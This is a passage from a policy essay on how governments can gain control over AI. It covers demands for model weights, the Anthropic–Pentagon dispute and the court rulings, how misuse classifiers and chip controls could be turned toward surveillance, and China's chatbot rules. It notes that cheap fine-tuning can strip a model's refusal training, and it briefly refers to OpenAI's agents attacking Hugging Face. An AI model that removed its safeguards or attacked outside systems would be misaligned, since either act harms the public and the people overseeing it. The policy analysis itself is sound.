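| Model weights | The ability to run and retrain the model without the company | The public, if somebody steals the state's copy | The state's own rules and its supply of computing power |
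| A model without safeguards | Help with tasks the normal version refuses | The public, if others gain access to it | The contract and the agency's own rules |
| Removal of limits on use | Permission to use the model for anything lawful | The people the state chooses to target | The law, as the government's lawyers read it |

The most familiar demand is for user data. Most AI companies can read their users' conversations, so police need a warrant but no backdoor to get them. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which investigators sought while pursuing the operator of a child abuse website.

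Having a model's weights gives the state much more. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training one of OpenAI's models on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo much of its refusal training. An agency with a model's weights could therefore remove most of the model's refusals without anyone's permission.

A government can have good reasons for wanting a model without safeguards. Officials who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon learn little if it refuses every question. They need the version without safeguards for a few weeks on a secure computer, which is far more limited than installing it in every police station.

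### Where the comparison with encryption fails

The best argument against encryption backdoors applies even if the government is completely trustworthy. No state can build a backdoor that only it can use, so a backdoor weakens everyone's security, including that of the state's own officials. Supplying a government with an AI model without limits on its use, by contrast, mainly increases what the state can do. A citizen who fully trusted the government might still worry that thieves could steal the weights or that an unreliable model could harm the soldiers using it, but would have few other reasons to object. Opponents have to argue that the state itself might misuse the model, which is a harder argument to win against an elected government.

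When Apple encrypts a phone, the protection holds even if every other manufacturer cooperates with the police, but an AI company's refusal achieves little if a rival will supply an equally good model. Suppose that five companies could supply one and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper demand. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. If the government punishes one company for refusing and this lowers every company's chance of refusing to 50 percent, the chance that all five refuse drops to 3 percent. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, protects an army against one hijacked system, but it also gives a leader more chances to find a company willing to comply.

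### "All lawful uses"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about limits on how the government could use Anthropic's Claude models. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses a target and attacks it without human direction. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

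In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

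The surveillance argument is about what the word "lawful" permits. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A human analyst might use such data to follow a few dozen people, but an AI system could combine it with other records to profile millions. Every step might be legal because Congress never expected profiling on that scale. Government lawyers would also be the first to decide what was lawful, often in secret.

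Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

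Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this boycott.

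On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Congress wrote the older law to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, and Arab News reports that no American company had publicly been designated under it before. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was handling the negotiations for the Pentagon and is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

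### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the newer law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on cyber threats | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
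| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |

Lin found the government's evidence weak. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government was left with a general worry about trust, and Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She also noted news reports that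 the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, weeks after the designation. This is awkward for the government, though an agency can want a product from a supplier it would rather not depend on.

The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) considered how Anthropic trains Claude, before delivery, to decline certain tasks. This training had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix that problem. Judge Gregory Katsas held that such training "manipulates" the product within the meaning of the 2018 law. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but found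 that the statute does not require a bad motive.

Katsas's reading is broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software company just because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The reading could also cover a model that its developer had trained to refuse unlawful orders, since that training also changes what the product does. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But the same judges accepted Hegseth's finding on milder measures, and credited his preference for a "clean break" over checking each use of Claude. A president who wanted AI that never refused orders could cite this ruling to justify excluding suppliers whose models might refuse them.

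Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the label. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Rao's description is true of every company's models, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

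On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

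The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to reverse such rulings.

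The September ruling leaves the ban in place. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once", because either designation alone puts contractors who rely on Claude at legal risk.

### Contract dispute or retaliation?

Both courts also considered whether the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and they reached opposite conclusions based on much the same events.

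Katsas emphasized that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. The Pentagon had hired the company even though it had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

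Lin pointed out that the two limits had also existed for years without causing alarm. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. The government also weakened its own case by claiming that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, because signing the clause would then not have removed the risk.

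The two courts' answers are easier to reconcile because they were partly judging different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why civilian agencies with no military role had to stop too, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use Claude in its accounts department. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for these broader measures.

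At a hearing in California, a judge asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. A power to cut critics off from government work would be very useful to a leader trying to silence opponents, since so many large companies depend on such work.

### Who may limit the state

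The Pentagon had a serious point about control. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. After the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

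This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Nobody disputed that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The argument is a much weaker defence of the boycott, which tried to punish Anthropic for its refusal by hurting its business in markets unrelated to war.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary must balance the "competing risks" of the technology. That seems right for a choice between two missile guidance systems. It is less satisfactory for domestic surveillance, because the executive would be deciding how closely it may watch the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

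Anthropic's limits would have been a weak safeguard even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A later chief executive could also have dropped the limits in exchange for a larger contract.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but does not want companies to set the limits on surveillance. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the government may not punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. But he objects to letting a few powerful people decide in "closed-door contract negotiations" how much surveillance Americans face, and he blames Congress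 for failing to pass privacy laws.

A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, including those that build their own models, and it would answer the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic. On surveillance, the House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive, which the secretary can rewrite. Congress could turn the directive's requirement for human judgement over the use of force into law, and give its own auditors access to the classified records that would show whether the military obeyed.

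## How controls built against misuse can be turned on the public

Companies and regulators already run controls meant to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Some of these controls record what ordinary people do or can block them from using AI, so a government that wants to use AI to watch or silence people doesn't always need new access to a company's systems. It may only need to change a setting or add a name to a list. Using a system or legal power beyond its original purpose is called *function creep*, and it can happen without any plan to seize power.

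| Control | What it collects or blocks | Who holds the switch | Order that would redirect it | What would resist the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Names and documents; blocks people who fail | The AI company or its contractor | Hand over the list, or refuse these people | Deleting documents after the check |
| Logs and classifiers of requests | What each user asks; blocks or reports some requests | The company's safety team | Add these topics | Short storage times; outside approval of new topics |
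| Registers of large compute users | Who trains large models, and on how many chips | A government department | Include smaller users | A threshold fixed by statute |
| Chips that report location or accept remote limits | Where chips are; can slow or stop them | The chipmaker or the issuer of chip licences | Stop renewing this customer's licence | Several independent issuers |
| Licences for developers | Test results and security plans; blocks unlicensed work | A regulator | Find a reason to refuse this company | Narrow criteria and review by a court |

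AI companies check identities mainly to decide who may use their riskiest capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. As long as the checks cover only a small group of security researchers, a government can learn little about the public from them. A law requiring them for everyone would tie every conversation to a real name and prevent anyone the government had banned from simply opening another account. Stored identity documents can also be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor.

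A company usually needs to know that a customer qualifies, not who she is. A university could give its biologists a digital credential that proves they work in an approved laboratory without revealing their names. Nobody could then trace a biologist who misused the system. An outside body could keep the names and release one only on a judge's order, but, as with the Clipper chip's keys, this would offer little protection against a president who controlled that body.

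### A classifier with 100 million users

A *classifier* is a program that sorts requests into categories, such as harmless and dangerous. Suppose one screens 100 million users for questions about building weapons and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, or about 100,000 people. If there are 100 plotters and the classifier catches 90 of them, only about 1 in 1,100 flagged people is a plotter. A safety team has to clear the others before anyone calls the police. At ten minutes each, this would keep nine people busy for a year.

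The list would be far longer if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of *messages*. A user who sends 100 innocent messages would then have a chance of

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 percent

of triggering at least one false alarm. If every user sent that many, the classifier would flag about 9.5 million innocent people.

Suppose a government makes the company use the classifier to flag questions about protests and opposition meetings instead of weapons queries. Two million users ask such questions, and the classifier catches 80 percent of them. It flags 1.6 million people correctly and 98,000 wrongly, so 94 percent of the list is right. The list is more accurate than before, even though the classifier is no better, because people who ask these questions are much more common than people planning to build a weapon.

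The government may not care about the remaining errors either. For a safety team, reporting an innocent chemist to the police is a serious mistake. But a leader who wants people to stop asking about protests may be content if a few who never asked also lose their permits, since that frightens everyone else. He could then do without the staff who clear innocent people, and those employees are also the most likely to notice that the classifier has changed.

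In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a database of known child abuse images. Security researchers objected that a government could have other pictures added to the database, such as a protest poster. Apple replied that it would use an image only if child protection groups in at least two countries had supplied it, and that its staff would examine an account only after about 30 matches. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

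An AI company could adopt the two-country rule for its classifiers, but the rule would be harder to enforce. Two organisations can compare their lists of pictures entry by entry. A classifier learns from examples, so someone could change what it flags without renaming any of its categories. Outside auditors would have to send it political questions regularly and check whether it flagged them.

If a classifier refuses dangerous requests and keeps no record of them, the government cannot seize a list of the people who made them. But without records, the company cannot spot a plotter who divides his plan into 50 harmless-looking questions over a month. Keeping logs for only 30 days would let the company catch some of these plotters and would limit the past records an official could demand, though the official could still order the company to send new requests as they arrived.

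### Registers and chips

A register of large compute users would contain hardly any private citizens. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier, and that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule applied to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A leader could use a register with that threshold to find companies to pressure, but not to identify his critics.

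The register could still expand without anyone deciding to expand it, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years, which a university or a large newspaper could afford. Legislators would have to raise the threshold regularly to keep the register as narrow as it was.

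Chips could also report where they are. In a method described by O'Gara and colleagues, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The result can suggest that a chip has reached the wrong country, but it does not show what anyone is using the chip for.

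Chip licences give the authorities much more power. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new key. Whoever issues the keys can shut down a customer's chips by withholding new ones, without ordering anyone to switch them off. The customer's staff, who might have refused an order to switch off a newspaper's AI, would have no say.

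O'Gara and colleagues discuss government misuse at some length and suggest several safeguards. Governments would monitor only the most dangerous hardware. A sealed part of the chip would let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Chipmakers would publish how the on-chip mechanism works, so that customers could check what data it sends. Chips would accept only updates that several countries had approved. The law, or even the constitution, would specify which officials may see which information.

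Shared control can backfire if its rules are carelessly written. Suppose five countries can sign chip licences. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut a customer down by refusing. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to shut a customer down and three approvals to license a dangerous one.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves, without sending data to anyone. This would protect privacy, but chips that their owners cannot override would enforce bad rules as strictly as good ones.

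Authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and O'Gara and colleagues think it is unclear how much chip controls would add to this surveillance. They seem right about location reports, since a citizen's phone reveals far more about her than a chip in a distant data centre does. Remote limits are more worrying because they could let a government switch off the AI systems that an opposition party relies on, which a camera network cannot do.

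### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee approved a softer version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

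Bill Huizenga, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would allow chipmakers to use on-site audits or sworn statements as well as location checks. It would also allow the commerce secretary to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it.

The amendment's limits are weaker than they look, because they would not forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, or a *geofence* that disables a chip outside a permitted area. They say only that nothing in the amendment may be read "to direct the Secretary to" require either. Another clause lets him demand "enhanced" security mechanisms after further study, and a future secretary could argue that these include remote shut-off. Congress could close this gap by writing "authorize" instead of "direct".

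The amendment uses the same phrase about chips inside the United States, but a secretary would have a weaker argument there, because the amendment gives him powers only over chips sent to or moved within other countries.

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. The last lawmaker whose consent was needed had just agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had still not endorsed it in November.

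Chipmakers object most strongly to remote switches. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company accepts optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

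The security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that companies sell the same chips at home and abroad. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in American military systems or disable them. A president could also exploit the fact that the chips are the same, because once every chip contains a remote switch, only a legal rule about where officials may use it protects domestic customers. The objection is much weaker against audits, or against a location check that cannot change how the chip works.

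### Licences for developers

A regulator can pressure a company that needs a licence without refusing it one. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, Richard Nixon told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the renewals of its two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both licences but spent more than two years and over a million dollars defending them.

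An AI regulator could do the same by delaying a decision until a company made its model avoid certain political topics. The law could limit the licensing criteria to security and dangerous capabilities, and exclude the political content that China's registration system covers. It could also set a deadline, after which the regulator would have to give a judge its reasons for withholding the licence. Automatically approving any application still undecided at the deadline would be simpler, but it could let a dangerous model through if the regulator was short of staff.

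### Systems that outgrew their purpose

American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages under a 2008 law, partly to prevent terrorism. The FBI can search the resulting database, which also contains messages from Americans who were in contact with those foreigners. A court opinion released in May 2023 revealed that FBI staff had searched it for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient links to foreign influence.

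The FBI then tightened its rules, for example by requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to under 60,000 in 2023. People outside the FBI could discover the misuse because the system recorded every search and they checked those records.

Financial monitoring grew with less notice. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth about $75,000 in today's money. The government left the threshold unchanged for the next fifty years while prices rose, and by 2023 banks were filing about 20 million of these reports a year.

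Function creep often starts with a case that few people would object to. Singapore's government promised in 2020 that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace covid infections. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could also obtain the data and had done so in a murder investigation. After public criticism, parliament restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

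Luca, a widely used private covid app in Germany, recorded visits to restaurants and other venues on a central system, and health offices could request the records. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating a man's death got a health office to obtain the details of 21 restaurant guests, although the law allowed the data to be used only for tracing infections.

The government's own Corona-Warn-App stayed within its purpose. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and stored them. When someone tested positive, her phone could publish its codes, and other phones checked for matches by themselves. The police couldn't demand a central list of who had met whom, because no such list existed. Both apps operated under the same legal system, so their technical designs probably explain the different outcomes. But the privacy protections also prevented health officials from using the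 app to see where infections were clustering.

AI companies cannot fully copy this design. A phone can compare codes by itself, but most AI models run on company servers, which must read a question to answer it. A company could still run its classifier in a sealed part of the server that passes on only requests about weapons, and let outsiders verify which program is running there.

These cases don't show how often function creep happens. Journalists have little reason to report on a database that its owners use only as promised, and some misuse never becomes public.

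### Surveillance as the price of safety

Preventing misuse might one day seem to require far more intrusive controls. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

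Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He is particularly concerned about people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide.

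Threats of punishment don't deter such people, so governments would have to stop them in advance. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He expects that the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once easily made bombs had destroyed a few cities.

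Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper he leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh the dangers, which include helping despots survive rebellions. But he notes that a government might have only days to react to a black ball, too little time to build a surveillance system, so it could build one beforehand and use it sparingly. He accepts that this might make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that home cameras activated only by warrant would be hard to dismantle if the wrong people gained power.

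Bostrom's own reasoning shows how effective the surveillance would have to be. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed lies somewhere between 1 and 100,000, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that *N* attackers are enough is then

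log₁₀(*N*)/5.

For 8,000 attackers, this is 78 percent. The figure would fall to 72 percent if surveillance stopped half of them, and to 38 percent if it stopped 99 percent. Under these assumptions, a system that caught only half the attackers would provide very little protection but would give a government much of the power to abuse its citizens.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a weak objection to the hypothesis, since a sufficiently destructive technology would need only one such person, but it is a better reason to doubt that most dangerous technologies would be black balls. A more serious problem with the freedom tags is who controls them. Bostrom has both AI and people watch the officers for abuse, but a leader who appointed those people and chose the AI could still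 abuse the system.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend *resilience*, or making society harder to damage, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. For example, companies could repair software flaws faster, and health agencies could get better at detecting outbreaks. These defences work regardless of the attacker or the AI model used, and most do not require a list of AI users.

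*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls restricting access "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one capable model leaks, the restriction fails. According to a summary by the education writer Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary interventions limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. The 100,000 innocent users whom the weapons classifier flagged are an example.

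The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument. Checks on customers would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents, but stronger defences at Hugging Face might have.

But resilience requires far more people to act than restricting access does. Thousands of hospitals and water companies would have to improve their security, while a rule about access might bind only ten AI companies. The follow-up acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking. It warns that if they keep neglecting resilience, they may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

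Resilience is also weakest against attacks that kill many people quickly. Scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but the official death toll had already reached about 1.5 million. An attacker could design a deadlier pathogen, so some restrictions at the source make sense for biology even if resilience is the better general policy.

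Governments can impose those restrictions without watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A leader who took over the DNA companies' records would learn which laboratories ordered what, but almost nothing about his political opponents. If either screening DNA orders or reading everyone's AI conversations would stop the same attack, a government should choose the screening.

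## China's generative AI rules: public safety and protection of the regime in one system

China uses one set of rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to protect users from fraud, discrimination and harmful advice, and to protect the Communist Party from criticism and organized opposition. A chatbot has to meet both sets of requirements to get through the same procedure, so political control was part of the system from the start.

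### What the law requires

The main law is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 first requires both companies and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Party officially lists 12 of these, including democracy, equality and patriotism. The article then bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, along with obscenity and false information.

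Most of the other duties would look familiar in Europe or California. Companies must try to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age or health, respect copyright and privacy, and make answers more accurate. They need a legal basis, usually consent, to train a model on personal information. They must also guard against minors becoming addicted to their services and handle complaints.

Companies must keep users' conversations confidential, but if they find someone using the service for illegal activity, they must act against the user, store the records and report to the authorities. These reports help the police catch fraudsters, and because inciting subversion is a crime in China, they also help them catch dissidents who ask a chatbot to improve a manifesto.

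A service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This test is based on a system's influence on the public, whereas Biden's 2023 reporting rule used a computing threshold. A modest essay-writing chatbot may therefore need an assessment, but the Measures don't cover a far more capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

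### One chatbot's route to approval

A Chinese company building a general-purpose chatbot would work from a national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so ignoring it would be risky.

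| What the company checks | Size of the check | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| The filtered training data | At least 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each medium | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
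| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The tests cover 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list doesn't include help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, though a non-binding framework that the same standards committee published in September 2025 covers both.

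A model could satisfy the 90 percent rule despite failing every question on the three plainly political risks. These three, out of 31, are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The company needs at least 50 questions on each, so a bank of 2,000 could contain as few as 150. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about 75 of them, and a model that failed all 75 but passed everything else would score 92.5 percent.

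That model would fail the refusal test. The test requires at least 20 questions on each of the three political risks, or 60 in a bank of 500, so a sample of 300 would include about 36. To pass, the model may answer no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, so it would have to refuse at least 21 of the 36 political ones even if it refused all the others.

The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. The company has to train it to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than blocking a list of words. This gives officials influence over what the chatbot tells people as well as what it leaves out.

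The company then makes two filings. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the algorithm filing goes to the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial counterpart. The CAC is a government agency, and the same office also serves the Party's commission on cyberspace. Companies generally wait for the regulator to accept a filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence rather than a notification.

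The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also test companies' models with their own questions, including some about Xi Jinping. An employee of one Hangzhou company said that it failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the process took months. Such uncertainty encourages companies to make their models refuse more than the written rules require. The wait has since shortened, at least in Beijing, where officials now guide companies individually and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

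### After launch

The standard requires the company to screen what users type, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The company must also update its list of at least 10,000 keywords at least once a week and its test questions at least once a month, so a ban on a new subject could reach every chatbot in the country within days.

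Running a model on the user's own phone gives less privacy than one might expect. A module on the phone checks the model's answers against a keyword list and keeps safety logs. It must be able to upload these logs when the phone is online or export them.

Labelling rules have applied since September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes a visible label for viewers and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number. Social media platforms look for it and add their own code. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep the logs for at least six months. These rules help viewers recognize a faked video of a politician, but they could also help the police trace the maker of a satirical one, since the provider may be able to match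 the reference number to an account.

If the company turns its chatbot into a virtual friend, it must also follow rules that five agencies issued in April 2026, Latham & Watkins reports. The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026).

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) says that companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service. If a user's life or health is clearly in danger, the company must intervene and, where necessary, call an emergency contact. It also needs separate consent to train models on users' conversations. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needs a security assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for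 the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the rules ban content encouraging suicide. Little of this obviously protects the Party, although companies have to monitor private conversations closely to detect despair.

### How many services have registered

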